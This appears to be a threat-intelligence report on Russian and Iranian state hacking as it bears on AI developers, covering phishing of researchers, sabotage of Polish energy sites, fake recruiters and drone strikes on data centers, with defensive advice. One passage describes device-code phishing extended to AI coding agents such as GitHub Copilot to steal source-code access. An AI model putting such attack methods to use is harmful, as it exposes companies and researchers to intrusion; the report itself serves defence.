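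| Device-code phishing | Blocking device codes | Some equipment and programs need them, and other sign-in features stay open |
| Forgotten applications | Regular reviews of permissions | An intruder can add an application between reviews |
| Stolen tokens | Tokens that expire quickly | A refresh token or a registered device can obtain new ones |
| Forged tokens | Strict protection of the sign-in server and its key | An intruder who already controls the server can sign in as anyone |

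Blocking device codes would probably disrupt work the least of these measures, because most employees never need one. Microsoft recommends blocking them wherever possible. A company that needs them for meeting-room screens can allow them only for the accounts and networks those screens use. The block does not affect app passwords or tokens collected after a normal login, so it would not have stopped the groups that misuse Google's sign-in features.

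A hardware key is a small device that an employee plugs into a computer or taps on a phone to log in. It checks the site's address and does not work on a fake site, so it would probably have protected Star Blizzard's second victim. It would also have protected the administrator at the first organization if the account no longer accepted phone prompts instead. It does not stop device-code phishing because the victim uses the key on Microsoft's real page.

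Permission reviews address the weakness that let attackers use a guessed password at Microsoft to reach executives' email. The reviews have to cover applications as well as people, and reviewers have to be willing to remove a permission without being sure that nothing depends on it. Microsoft advises being especially suspicious of applications that can open every mailbox, and recommends limiting each to the mailboxes it needs.

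Short-lived tokens help most when a thief has copied only an access token. In device-code phishing, the attacker usually receives a refresh token too, so the company has to revoke it. Limiting who can register new devices blocks the method that Storm-2372 and GTG-20006 used to keep their access. This limit would have done little against Star Blizzard at its first victim, where the hackers controlled an administrator account and could have changed the rules.

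Companies can also watch for logins from unfamiliar places. Midnight Blizzard, Storm-2372 and Star Blizzard all chose internet connections that would look normal, so a list of suspicious addresses is of little use against them. Microsoft still expects logins through home connections to set off some alerts, because the hackers' locations and habits don't match the real user's.

After a break-in, defenders have to find everything the intruder added, such as devices, passkeys, backup codes and applications. If they only change the password, they may end the employee's old sessions but leave the intruder's connected.

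### What this implies for AI researchers' accounts

Microsoft is the only named victim in these cases that builds or hosts large AI models, so what follows is inference.

Russian hackers may be more likely to target an AI developer's policy staff than its engineers. They mostly pursue people who deal with governments, defense or Ukraine, and some policy staff advise ministries or used to work in them. Employees who investigate hackers are also likely targets. Midnight Blizzard searched Microsoft's email for information about itself, and it would have the same reason to look for information at Anthropic, which has published a detailed account of the group's work.

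Researchers are also easy to approach. Their papers show their names and subjects, they often work with people at universities, and it is normal for a stranger to invite them to speak at an online seminar. A spy who had broken into a co-author's account could mention a real draft. The researcher could check whether the email was genuine by phoning the co-author on a number they already had, but an emailed reply might go to the spy.

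Programmers may be less wary of device codes than other employees, because some of their tools use one for every new sign-in. *The risks of device code authentication for AI coding agents* (Oren and Edry, 2026) showed in laboratory tests that device code phishing can extend to AI coding agents, with GitHub's Copilot as the example. A token for such an agent could give an attacker access to a company's private source code.

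How much a thief gains depends on what the account can access. A researcher's mail and documents would reveal ideas, results and plans, which may be worth more to a spy than an older model's weights. They would not normally include the weights, but they can contain passwords to other systems, because employees do save passwords in shared files, as they did at Star Blizzard's first victim. A single token can also be enough to reach other systems if its permissions are too broad. In one criminal case that Anthropic describes, hackers used a stolen developer token to take full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours.

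An AI developer can reduce this danger by requiring a separate account, a hardware key and a company-managed computer for access to weights and training systems. A phished mailbox would then expose only its own contents. Several of these groups prefer to target personal accounts. The company has much less control over those, so it has to persuade its researchers to protect them and keep work out of them.

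## Could Russian military intelligence sabotage AI infrastructure?

There is no public evidence that the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, has attacked AI infrastructure or prepared to do so. But it has attacked systems similar to those in AI data centers, such as substations, network devices and the software that manages large numbers of machines. Most of its destructive operations have hit Ukraine or countries that support it.

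### The GRU's record of sabotage

In December 2015 the GRU's Sandworm group cut off electricity to more than 230,000 people in Ukraine (ThaiCERT, *Sandworm Hackers Target Polish Power Plants Using DynoWiper Malware*, 2026). The hackers had spent at least six months in the power companies' networks. The outage lasted only hours (Miller, *Russian government hackers blamed for major recent cyberattack on Polish energy grid*, 2026) because engineers could drive to the substations and close the circuit breakers by hand. A year later Sandworm cut power to part of Kyiv for about an hour using Industroyer, a program that sends commands directly to electrical equipment.

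Sandworm caused another power cut in Ukraine on October 10, 2022, which lasted less than a day. The group had been in the victim's network since at least June, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian APT Sandworm Disrupted Power in Ukraine Using Novel OT Techniques*. Proska, Wolfram and colleagues (2023) concluded in *Sandworm Disrupts Power in Ukraine Using a Novel Attack Against Operational Technology* that the hackers probably opened a substation's circuit breakers with tools already part of the control system. Two days after the power cut, Sandworm ran a wiper, malicious software that destroys data or disables machines, to hamper the investigation. SC Magazine reported that John Hultquist of Mandiant, which investigated the attack, thought it was meant to have a psychological effect.

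Unlike these power cuts, NotPetya spread to other countries. In June 2017, Sandworm sent this wiper to companies through M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian accounting program, according to ESET. The hackers had begun adding backdoors to M.E.Doc's updates about ten weeks earlier. NotPetya copied itself from computer to computer and spread abroad through the internal networks of foreign companies with offices in Ukraine. The shipping company Maersk needed about ten days to rebuild 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers. The White House estimated the worldwide damage at more than $10 billion, a rough figure because many victims never published their losses.

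On February 24, 2022, about an hour before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems on a satellite network owned by the American company Viasat. They had broken into the network's management system and used it to send commands that overwrote part of the modems' memory. Ukraine's military relied on the service, but modems failed across Europe, and operators in Germany lost remote contact with 5,800 wind turbines, though the turbines kept generating power. Viasat spent weeks shipping replacement modems. Western governments blamed Russia, and analysts generally attribute the attack to the GRU.

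Since then Sandworm has mostly used wipers. ESET investigated more than ten destructive attacks by the group in 2025, almost all of them in Ukraine. The hackers typically gain full control of a company's Windows network, then spread the wiper through the feature that sends settings to every computer. Preparation can be fairly short. *Russian hackers teamed up to wipe data at Ukrainian grain firm* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that another Russian-aligned group broke into a Ukrainian grain company in July 2025 and probably handed its access to Sandworm, which wiped the company's data in September. Sandworm has occasionally used this method outside Ukraine. In October 2022 it attacked logistics companies in Ukraine and Poland and disguised the operation as criminal extortion.

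### The attack on Poland's energy sites

On December 29, 2025, in freezing weather, hackers attacked at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland, two combined heat and power plants, and a manufacturer. No household lost heat or power. In its *Energy Sector Incident Report*, CERT Polska, a national cyberattack response team, compared the operation to arson.

The hackers entered the wind and solar farms' networks through firewalls that were accessible from the internet and did not require two-factor authentication. Many of the devices behind the firewalls still had their factory passwords. The hackers loaded corrupted software onto some controllers and deleted the files on others. They also gave network devices unusable addresses so that technicians would take longer to restore them. Grid operators lost contact with the farms, but the farms kept generating power. CERT Polska found that the national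 grid would have stayed stable even if all 30 had stopped.

The larger heat and power plant supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. Intruders had been in its network as early as March 2025, though investigators could not confirm that they were the same people who attacked in December. The December attackers started a wiper on more than 100 machines. The plant's security software detected changes to decoy files it had placed on those machines and stopped the wiper. The attackers altered the wiper and tried again the same day, without success.

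The hackers got further at a smaller plant that heats the homes of about 50,000 people. According to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, they went from a wind farm into a private mobile network that a grid operator used to communicate with its equipment. There they found one of the plant's controllers, which still had its factory password. They studied the plant's systems for about a week, then stopped several industrial controllers and locked them with a password. A steam turbine and a water treatment system shut down. Staff reset the controllers and reloaded them from backups while the hackers were still in the network, and the outage was short.

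The plant's managers at first blamed a maintenance contractor and reported the fault only for information. CERT Polska suspected an attack because it knew about the other attacks that day.

Officials have described the danger more strongly than the investigators have. A Polish minister said the country had come "very close" to a blackout, according to The Record's *Russia's FSB blamed for Poland grid attack as UK and EU impose*. The British government said 500,000 people could have lost electricity, but CERT Polska's report gives a similar figure for the larger plant's heating customers.

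### Was it the GRU or the FSB?

ESET, whose software blocked the wiper, attributed it to Sandworm with medium confidence. The wiper resembled one that Sandworm had used in Ukraine, and the hackers had spread it in the same way. ESET also knew of no other group that had recently used wipers in the European Union. Dragos' *Poland Power Grid Attack Targets Distributed Energy Facilities* also named Sandworm, with moderate confidence.

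CERT Polska found that the hacked servers and routers used in the attack closely matched the infrastructure of a different group, which researchers link to the FSB. It thought the wiper did not resemble Sandworm's earlier tools closely enough to attribute the attack to Sandworm, but it could not rule out Sandworm's involvement.

The two findings are compatible, because ESET had not seen how the hackers got in and attributed only the wiper. One group may have broken in and another done the damage, as at the Ukrainian grain company. In July 2026 Britain and the EU blamed the FSB's Centre 16. The EU's statement, EEAS's *Cyber / Russia*, says the centre "carried out" the sabotage and does not mention a role for the GRU. Their attribution is the best available answer, since governments have more intelligence to draw on, but neither announcement set out its evidence. Russian President Vladimir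 Putin had called European accusations of sabotage baseless the month before.

If the official finding is right, the GRU has lost its near-monopoly on destructive hacking. CERT Polska said nobody had publicly linked the FSB group to a destructive attack before. A data center operator that prepares only for Sandworm's methods could miss an attack by a second Russian service with similar aims.

### Sabotage in 2026 and intrusions into cloud-hosted equipment

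Russia-linked hackers have also damaged water facilities, factories and food companies in the West, according to Meduza's *Russia-linked hackers are exploiting poorly secured industrial systems to sabotage factories* (2026), which summarizes a Bloomberg investigation. Pipes burst, food spoiled and fires broke out. The GRU may not have ordered these attacks, since Russia also tolerates and sponsors independent groups.

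Russia increasingly hires local criminals for physical sabotage in Europe. *Russian sabotage & cyber attacks hit all time high* (Cole, 2026) cites figures from the risk company Dragonfly showing that Russian officers carried out 64 percent of recorded incidents before 2022 and fewer than one in ten since 2024. In November 2026, Britain's defense ministry and its domestic intelligence agency, MI5, warned companies supplying Ukraine's military that they faced a greater threat of sabotage.

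The GRU activity closest to AI infrastructure is a campaign against network equipment in Amazon's cloud. Between 2021 and 2025, hackers broke into firewalls and similar devices that customers had misconfigured while running them as software on servers rented from Amazon, according to AWS's *Amazon Threat Intelligence identifies Russian cyber threat group targeting Western critical infrastructure* (2025). Amazon linked the hackers to the GRU with high confidence, partly because they shared infrastructure with Sandworm. Amazon's security chief told The Record that there were more than ten victim organizations.

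The hackers probably copied employees' passwords from the traffic passing through the devices. They then tried the passwords on the victims' other online services, though the attempts that Amazon saw failed. They mainly targeted energy companies, but they also tried to log in to telecom companies and services that store source code. Amazon does not report any destruction or mention AI systems. The case matters to AI developers that rent computing power because a customer's badly configured firewall can let hackers in even when the cloud provider is secure.

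### What a training cluster depends on

A training cluster is a group of chips, often tens of thousands, that work on one model and constantly exchange results. If a shared system fails, the whole training run may stop. The comparisons below are inferences from what the equipment does, and details vary by site.

| Part of the cluster | What happens if it fails | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Grid supply | The chips stop unless batteries and generators can power them | Power cuts in Ukraine |
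| Cooling controls | The chips slow down or switch off to avoid overheating | Controllers stopped at the smaller Polish plant |
| Network equipment | The chips can't exchange results | Devices reset at the Polish sites |
| Storage | The run may lose its data and saved progress | Wipers in Ukraine and Poland |
| Management software | Operators may lose control of many machines at once | Viasat's modems |

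The cooling system probably most resembles what Russian hackers have already attacked. It uses industrial controllers, and electronic drives that set the speed of pumps and fans. At the smaller Polish plant, the hackers stopped three Siemens controllers and connected to two ABB drives, although CERT Polska could not tell whether they did anything to the drives.

Past attacks are a less exact precedent for an attack on an AI cluster's storage. The wiper in Poland was a Windows program, while AI clusters mostly run Linux. Sandworm has used Linux wipers in Ukraine, but it would still have to learn how a particular cluster stores its data. Management software would let an attacker avoid some of this work. At Viasat, the hackers only had to send commands through a system that already controlled every modem.

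A cluster can resemble a past target and still be harder to reach. A large data center has more security staff than an unattended wind farm and is less likely to leave factory passwords in place. Its weak point may be a connection that its staff do not control, such as a cooling contractor's remote access. The hackers got into the smaller Polish plant this way, through the grid operator's private network.

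Sabotage of a cluster might also look like an accident. Chips and cables fail often when there are tens of thousands of them, so engineers are used to interruptions. If they restart everything right away, they may erase the evidence, as the Polish plant's staff did when they reset the controllers.

### What an outage would cost

Suppose a cluster has 100,000 chips and an hour of computing on each is worth $2. Every hour of downtime then costs $200,000, and a full day costs:

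100,000 chips × $2 × 24 hours = $4.8 million

A six-hour power cut would cost $1.2 million in idle time, plus the value of any unsaved work. Developers limit the lost work by regularly saving checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights and everything else needed to resume training. With a checkpoint every hour, a sudden stop destroys at most another $200,000 of work. This is a small loss for a company that trains frontier models.

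The loss is much larger if the attacker also destroys the checkpoints. A developer 90 days into a run would have used $432 million of computing and might have to start again. It can prevent this by keeping recent copies of the checkpoints on a separate system, where the cluster's administrators cannot delete them, though it must then protect those copies from theft too.

Even with its training progress saved in checkpoints, the developer would lose the use of another $432 million of computing if damage kept the same cluster idle for 90 days, not counting the cost of repairs. It could resume from a checkpoint elsewhere only if it found enough spare chips.

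Russia's own AI industry suffered this kind of damage in October 2026, when Ukrainian drones hit three data centers belonging to Yandex, Russia's largest internet company. Fire and smoke probably damaged all three of Yandex's supercomputers, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development* (2026). Soot may have reached the electronics through cooling systems that draw in outside air. Cleaning could take months, and replacing the damaged Nvidia chips could take years because of shortages. An American developer could probably replace chips sooner, since US export controls don't stop it from buying them.

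Hackers would find it harder to do this much damage. The GRU's known cyberattacks have mainly destroyed data or the software inside devices, and victims could usually reload or replace what they lost. To ruin the chips in a cluster, an attacker would probably have to interfere with power or cooling and defeat the automatic shutdowns that protect the hardware. Arson, or in wartime a drone or missile, would be more reliable.

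### Would Russia attack an American AI developer?

The GRU's record suggests it would be cautious. The destructive operations described above were mostly part of Russia's war on Ukraine or aimed at a neighbor that supports Ukraine. NotPetya cost American companies a great deal, but it reached them by spreading from Ukraine, and the United States later charged six of the hackers. A deliberate attack on a major American company would invite a much stronger response.

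The military benefit would also be small. Stopping a training run for a day would not help Russian troops, whereas cutting off the heating in Kyiv puts direct pressure on Ukraine. Russia had a diplomatic reason for restraint too. ASIS International's *PM Confirms Poland Stopped Major Cyberattack Targeting its Energy Grid* noted that the US government was brokering peace talks in early 2026. An attack could have turned the US against Russia.

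This restraint could weaken as armies use AI more. If Ukraine used a company's models to choose targets or guide drones, Russia might see the data centers that run them as military suppliers. It already treats European arms companies this way, according to the British warning. Russia would then have more reason to attack the computers that run models for military users than to attack a training cluster, because disabling those computers would have an immediate effect at the front.

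Russia and Ukraine have both attacked data centers during their war. Ukraine's strikes on Yandex were retaliation for Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centers, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. Iran has struck data centers in the Gulf. The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026) reported that Ukrainian drones also hit data centers run by the Russian bank Sber, worsening the Russian AI industry's shortage of chips and electricity. Russia now has a grievance and evidence that such attacks can work.

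Russia's hired saboteurs can reach a data center in Poland or Germany more easily than one in Texas, and an attack in Europe would challenge the United States less directly. A European site that serves Ukraine's military is therefore a more likely target than an American training cluster. Hackers could also choose a company because it is vulnerable. The Polish manufacturer had no connection to the energy sites, and the hackers seem to have chosen it because criminals had published its firewall settings.

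Russian hackers may already be preparing options for sabotage in the United States. Dragos assessed that the groups behind the 2015 and 2016 power cuts still scan industrial devices there, according to ASIS International. Scanning is common and does not mean an attack is planned. But spying and preparing for sabotage can look the same from inside a network, because both start with stealing passwords and studying the systems. An AI developer that finds the GRU in its network equipment should check its cooling controls and backups, even if nothing seems missing or broken.

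## Whom does Iran spy on in technology and research?

Iran's hackers spy heavily on individuals such as dissidents, journalists, academics and officials. They also target aerospace, defense and telecom companies, and US prosecutors accuse an Iranian company of stealing research from hundreds of universities. No published account of these campaigns names a frontier AI developer as a victim. The closest cases involve computer science professors in Israel, software engineers who thought they were applying for jobs, and three engineers accused of taking chip secrets to Iran.

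### How APT42 wins a researcher's trust

The hackers of APT42, also called Charming Kitten, specialize in posing as journalists or conference organizers, and may write to a target for several weeks before asking for a login. Rozmann, Koksal and colleagues (2024) assess in *Uncharmed* that the group works for the Intelligence Organization of Iran's Revolutionary Guards.

In 2022 and 2023 the group broke into cloud accounts at legal organizations and nonprofits in the United States and Britain. The hackers posed as senior staff of well-known institutions and wrote from web addresses that looked almost identical to the real ones. They invited people to real events and, in one case, shared a folder of harmless documents that opened only after the victim entered a password.

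When a fake page failed to capture one victim's second factor, the hackers tried to sign in, and the victim approved the resulting prompt. The hackers looked for documents about Iran and the Middle East in the accounts they entered, and cleared the browser history after reading them.

In June 2025, after war broke out between Iran and Israel, the Iranian group Educated Manticore approached computer science professors at leading Israeli universities, along with cybersecurity experts and journalists. It had targeted scientists before, including an Israeli professor of nuclear physics in 2023. Check Point Research's *Iranian Educated Manticore Targets Leading Tech Academics* (2025) describes the June approach, in which someone claiming to work for a cybersecurity company wrote by email or WhatsApp. The first message contained no link for a filter to block. After a friendly exchange, the impostor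 proposed an online meeting, asked for the professor's email address and sent a link to a fake Google login page with that address already filled in.

The page could imitate most of Google's login steps, including text-message codes, authenticator apps and phone prompts. Check Point does not list hardware keys among those steps. The page also sent the hackers every keystroke as the victim typed, so a professor who grew suspicious before pressing "Next" might already have given away the password.

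Check Point found more than 130 web domains that the group had used since January 2025. One of its researchers told The Register that the hackers used one or two domains for each target, which suggests dozens of targets. Some targets recognized the deception. One noticed that the sender's name was spelled differently in the email and in the address, and another refused a link because it asked for a password. Check Point did not report how many professors gave the hackers access to their accounts.

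One message suggested meeting in person in Tel Aviv. This may only have been meant to make an online meeting seem easier, but Check Point could not rule out a physical threat. Iranian intelligence services have plotted to kidnap and kill people they regard as enemies, according to a British warning reported in *Iranian cyber spies used fake MRI scan results* (Martin, 2026). The head of Britain's MI5 counted more than 20 potentially lethal Iran-backed plots in the year to October 2025.

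The warning, which US and Dutch agencies joined, was about spyware that Iranian hackers sent to dissidents, activists and journalists after gaining their trust. The hackers disguised it as medical scans and familiar software, including the AI video tool RunwayML. It could read a victim's email and turn on the microphone, which helped the hackers work out where the person went and whom they met. Some of the stolen details later appeared on pro-Iranian leak sites. The methods closely match those of hackers the FBI links to Iran's intelligence ministry, so APT42 is probably not the only Iranian group that works this way.

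### Peach Sandstorm and borrowed university accounts

Peach Sandstorm, another state-backed group, uses password sprays, as Midnight Blizzard did against Microsoft, but on a much larger scale. Since February 2023 it has tried to break into thousands of organizations, according to Microsoft's *Peach Sandstorm password spray campaigns enable intelligence collection at high-value targets*. It was most interested in satellite, defense and pharmaceutical companies.

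Microsoft reported in 2024 that the group had used hacked university accounts to create subscriptions to Microsoft's Azure cloud, or had taken over subscriptions the accounts already had. The group then ran its own servers there and used them in attacks on government, defense and space organizations.

A university account can therefore be valuable to a spy even if it contains nothing secret. The attack traffic comes from Microsoft's cloud, which many organizations use every day and cannot simply block. If the university works with an AI developer, the same account may also have access to shared documents or code.

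### UNC1549 and the fake recruiters

UNC1549, which Check Point calls Nimbus Manticore and links to the Revolutionary Guards, poses as a recruiter to reach its targets. Check Point Research's *Nimbus Manticore Deploys New Malware Targeting Europe* (September 2025) reports that the group pursued staff in defense manufacturing, telecoms and aviation, with a growing focus on Denmark, Sweden and Portugal. The group used job offers on LinkedIn to infect 34 devices at 11 telecom companies, according to OffSeq's *UNC1549 Hacks 34 Devices in 11 Telecom Firms via LinkedIn Job Lures*, which summarizes a news report.

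The group also enters well-defended companies through their suppliers. Defense contractors often give partners a remote desktop that is supposed to show only a few programs. *Frontline Intelligence* (El-Banna, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that the hackers stole partners' logins, broke out of the restricted desktop and moved into the contractor's network. The hackers then read old password-reset emails and imitated them to deceive administrators.

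UNC1549 became busier after the United States began its military campaign against Iran on February 28, 2026. Check Point Research's *Fast and Furious* (2026) reports that the group impersonated aviation and software companies in the United States, Europe and the Middle East. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the targets included an American oil and gas company and that the security team Unit 42 saw the group's malware in up to five countries.

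The version most relevant to AI developers appeared in September 2026. *Iranian cyber spies target aviation, fintech developers with new malware* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that a recruiter who claimed to represent a major technology company asked a software engineer to complete a coding test. The engineer had to download a project and was encouraged to run it immediately. It contained malware that gave the hackers remote control of the computer. One of the malware's two forms worked on Windows, Linux and Macs.

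The Hacker News' *Iranian Hackers Pose as Recruiters to Deliver Cross-Platform RATs Through Coding Tests* (2026) describes malware that the security company Kaspersky found in Afghanistan, Egypt and Ethiopia. The hackers posed as recruiters and delivered the malware through coding tests. Kaspersky calls them Mirage Kitten, and the article identifies them as Nimbus Manticore. The known targets worked in aviation, aerospace and finance. But AI companies also commonly use coding tests in hiring, so the same method could be used against AI developers, and North Korean hackers already use fake coding tests.

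### The Mabna Institute and the universities

The largest alleged Iranian theft of research, also one of the oldest, targeted universities. In March 2018 US prosecutors charged nine people linked to the Mabna Institute, a company in Tehran, with hacking universities for the Revolutionary Guards (U.S. Department of Justice's *Nine Iranians Charged With Conducting Massive Cyber Theft Campaign*). In August 2026 prosecutors announced a wider indictment of 17 people, including the original nine. All 17 are presumed innocent.

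Prosecutors say the hackers targeted more than 100,000 professors' accounts from about 2013 to at least December 2017 and got into about 8,000. The victims worked at 144 American universities and 178 in other countries. The hackers allegedly took 31.5 terabytes of journals, theses, books and other research from every academic field, according to the announcement reproduced in Iran Watch's *17 Iranians Charged With Conducting Massive Cyber Theft Campaign* (2026).

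American universities had paid about $3.4 billion for access to the kind of material that was stolen. That figure is often mistaken for their losses, but they still had the journals after the theft.

Much of the demand seems to have been for ordinary academic literature. Prosecutors say the institute's founders set it up to help Iranian universities and research organizations get foreign scientific material. One website sold stolen papers to customers in Iran, including public universities. Another sold access to professors' accounts, which let buyers search foreign libraries themselves.

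The hackers also took employees' email from at least 42 American companies, according to the indictment, and some of them hacked the television company HBO. One defendant, whom prosecutors had charged separately, allegedly tried to extort about $6 million in Bitcoin from HBO. Contractors may therefore steal for themselves as well as for the state, which makes it harder to infer the government's interests from a list of victims.

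### What is alleged in the chip-secrets case?

On February 19, 2026, US prosecutors unsealed an indictment of three engineers in Silicon Valley: two sisters who had worked at Google, one as an intern, and the husband of one of the sisters. Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Googlers Charged With Stealing Phone Processor Secrets* (2026) reported that all three are Iranian nationals and that the secrets allegedly stolen from Google concerned Tensor, the processor in its Pixel phones. Google trains AI models in its data centers on different chips with a similar name.

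According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies*, the sisters copied Google files, including trade secrets, to channels on an outside messaging platform. Some of the secrets, which included material on processor security and cryptography, later ended up on personal devices and other employers' computers. Google's security systems detected the older sister's activity, and the company cut off her access in August 2023. She then allegedly signed a statement falsely claiming she had shared nothing outside the company.

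Prosecutors say she and her husband went on to photograph hundreds of screens showing confidential information from Google and from his employer, another technology company. The night before the couple flew to Iran in December 2023, she allegedly took about 24 photographs of his work screen. The photographs were opened on one of her devices while the couple were there.

The charges are conspiracy, theft and attempted theft of trade secrets, and obstruction of justice. No court had tested the evidence when prosecutors announced the charges, and the defendants are presumed innocent. Prosecutors did not accuse the Iranian government of directing the thefts or receiving the files. They also did not charge economic espionage, which covers theft meant to benefit a foreign government. The US attorney spoke of people who steal technology "for improper gain or to benefit countries that wish us ill",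 but did not say which applied here.

If the allegations are true, the case shows how employees can take chip secrets out of a company with strong security. It is not good evidence that the Iranian state runs a program to steal such secrets.

### What could Iran want from an AI developer?

The left column of this table lists what Iranian hackers have sought or allegedly stolen. The right column is inference.

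| Known interest | Possible equivalent at an AI developer |
|---|---|
| Contacts, messages and movements of dissidents and journalists | Users' conversations and account details |
| Views and plans of officials and policy experts | Mail of staff who advise governments |
| Aerospace, defense and satellite technology | Work for military customers |
| Academic papers and library access | Unpublished research and training methods |

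Of the data an AI developer holds, users' conversations are the closest match to what Iran has spied on before. A dissident may ask a chatbot to translate a letter to a lawyer or explain the rules for claiming asylum, and the account could reveal the person's plans and location. To read one dissident's conversations, Iran would probably try to steal that person's login rather than break into the AI company. A developer can make this harder by offering strong sign-in options and warning users about suspicious logins.

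Military work is another plausible target. In 2024 US prosecutors charged four Iranians over a hacking campaign against defense contractors and the Treasury and State departments (U.S. Department of Justice, *Justice Department Charges Four Iranian Nationals for Multi-Year Cyber Campaign*). An AI developer that supplies the US or Israeli military would, like those contractors, have information about what its customers are doing.

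There is less reason to think that Iran is following debates about AI policy. Jones (2026) reported in *State-linked actor targets US AI policy experts in credential phishing campaigns* that the hackers who targeted American AI policy experts that year were linked to China. The policy experts known to interest Iran mostly work on foreign affairs and the Middle East. A developer's staff who investigate Iranian hackers may be at greater risk, since APT42 has approached cybersecurity experts in Israel.

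AI researchers publish many of their papers for free, so Iran would gain less from a library theft like Mabna's than it would in fields with expensive journals. Unpublished research would be useful to a country with limited access to foreign technology, but Iran would have to look for it in private email and documents. Model weights would be more valuable, but nothing in these campaigns suggests that Iran has tried to steal any, and it can rent or download other models.

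### Are Iranian hackers technically weak?

US intelligence agencies describe Iran as a country that succeeds against poorly defended targets, and much of this record fits that description. Peach Sandstorm relies on people choosing bad passwords. APT42 misspelled a name it had invented. UNC1549 sometimes reset the password of a domain controller, a server that manages logins for a whole Windows network. This helped the hackers steal other passwords, but it typically broke the server and caused an outage, which risked drawing attention to the spying.

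The same group has done much more careful work. It left backdoors unused for months, until the victim had tried to remove the hackers. Each copy of the malware it installed after breaking in was different, so defenders who found one could not use it to identify the others. It signed some of its programs with genuine code-signing certificates and hid malware beside legitimate software from companies such as Microsoft and Nvidia. An ordinary security team would find all this difficult to clean up, though it required less patience and skill than the Russian operation against SolarWinds.

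AI may also be making up for some of the Iranian hackers' weaknesses. Check Point thought that APT42 had used AI to write its polished emails, and saw signs of AI-assisted programming in a backdoor that UNC1549 introduced during the 2026 war. A former head of the US National Security Agency warned in December 2026 that Iranian hackers were "hitting hard" with AI (Sabin, 2026, *Iran's hackers are gearing up for AI-powered disruption*). Spelling and grammar mistakes are therefore becoming a less reliable way to recognize these hackers.

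The technical skill hackers need depends on what they want to steal. To copy a frontier model's weights, they would have to get through several layers of security and move a large amount of data unnoticed. There is little public evidence that Iran could do this at a well-defended company. To read a researcher's mail, they may need only a believable story and a few weeks of conversation. Even Mabna's alleged success rate of 8 percent would be enough, because one account at a research lab can expose a whole team's work.

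### Which defenses fit?

Hardware keys and passkeys are the best protection against APT42's fake login pages, as long as the account no longer accepts weaker methods such as phone prompts. After one break-in, APT42 created an app password, so companies should turn off app passwords where nobody needs them. Almost any second factor would stop most of Peach Sandstorm's password guessing from succeeding.

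Employees can expose many impostors by calling the person's claimed employer on a published number or by sending their own meeting link. One of the people APT42 approached in 2025 wanted to use a genuine Google Meet link, but the hackers insisted on their own. An employee who meets that kind of insistence has good reason to end the conversation.

Personal accounts need the same protection as work accounts. APT42's fake pages mainly imitated Gmail, and the British warning said that hackers may try to move a target onto a personal device to escape workplace security. An employer can give researchers hardware keys for their own accounts, help them turn on the provider's strictest security settings and offer to check their phones after a suspicious message, though it can't monitor their private mail and shouldn't try.

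This help should extend to families, because Iranian hackers have also targeted relatives of defense and government officials, according to TechNadu's *SpearSpecter Cyberespionage Campaign Linked to Iranian IRGC Targets High-Value Officials*. Employees who have criticized the Iranian government may need more support than their job titles suggest, because Iran may be interested in them for reasons unrelated to AI.

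Fake recruiters are a harder problem for employers, because people who are looking for another job rarely tell their company's security team. An AI developer can announce that it will help staff check a recruiter without informing their managers. It can also tell staff never to run a coding test on a work computer, and to use a disposable virtual machine, a simulated computer that they can delete afterward. Blocking unapproved programs on work laptops also helps, but the developer should approve specific programs rather than anything with a valid digital signature, because UNC1549 has signed its malware.

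Partners and contractors should be able to reach only the systems they need, and their remote desktops need the same monitoring as employees' computers. After finding UNC1549, a company should rebuild infected machines and keep monitoring for months in case a dormant backdoor becomes active.

None of these measures would stop an employee with legitimate access from photographing a screen. Google's systems detected copied files, but a phone camera leaves no record on the company's network. The company can limit how many secrets each person can open and investigate unusual viewing. It should apply these rules to all staff, because singling out Iranian-born engineers would be unfair and would leave other employees unchecked.

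## What has Iran done to disrupt technology companies and data centers?

In 2026 Iran hit Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Bahrain with drones. Hackers working for its intelligence ministry also erased tens of thousands of devices at Stryker, an American maker of medical equipment. Iran has threatened Stargate UAE, a data center under construction in Abu Dhabi for OpenAI, but there are no public reports that it has struck the site or carried out a destructive cyberattack on a frontier AI developer.

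### Retaliation against companies

Iran often responds to military or political grievances by damaging something of economic value and publicizing the result. In August 2012, malware called Shamoon erased about 30,000 computers at Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, a few months after a similar attack on Iran's own oil industry. An unknown activist group claimed credit, but US officials blamed Iran. In February 2014, hackers wiped computers at the casino company Las Vegas Sands, whose main owner, Sheldon Adelson, had suggested that the United States explode a nuclear weapon in the Iranian desert as a warning. The US director of national intelligence later blamed Iran for the attack.

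Iranian hackers can retaliate quickly when they already have access to a target's networks. In July 2022, they took some Albanian government services offline shortly before an Iranian opposition group was due to hold a conference in Albania. They had been in the government's networks for more than a year, according to The Record's *FBI takes down leak sites tied to Iran’s Ministry of Intelligence*.

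### The strikes on Amazon's data centers

Iranian drones struck two UAE data centers belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, and damaged a third in Bahrain before dawn on March 1, 2026, a day after the war with the United States and Israel began. The Next Web (2026) reported that banks, payment companies and ride-hailing apps across the Gulf lost service. AWS said the strikes damaged buildings and cut off power, and that water used to fight the fires caused further damage.

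AWS divides each region into availability zones, each made up of one or more data centers. A customer who keeps copies in two zones can normally keep operating if one of them fails. The drones knocked out two of the UAE's three zones at once. AWS later admitted that the damage was more than its multi-zone services could withstand, according to *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data* (Tangermann, 2026). Customers with backups in another region were much better off.

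Tangermann also reports a drone attack on the Bahrain sites in April. On July 21 the Revolutionary Guards said they had destroyed Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain with cruise missiles, in retaliation for a US strike on an unfinished nuclear power plant. There was no independent confirmation of the claim the next day, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain*. AWS's status page showed the Bahrain region as down, but the region had been down for months.

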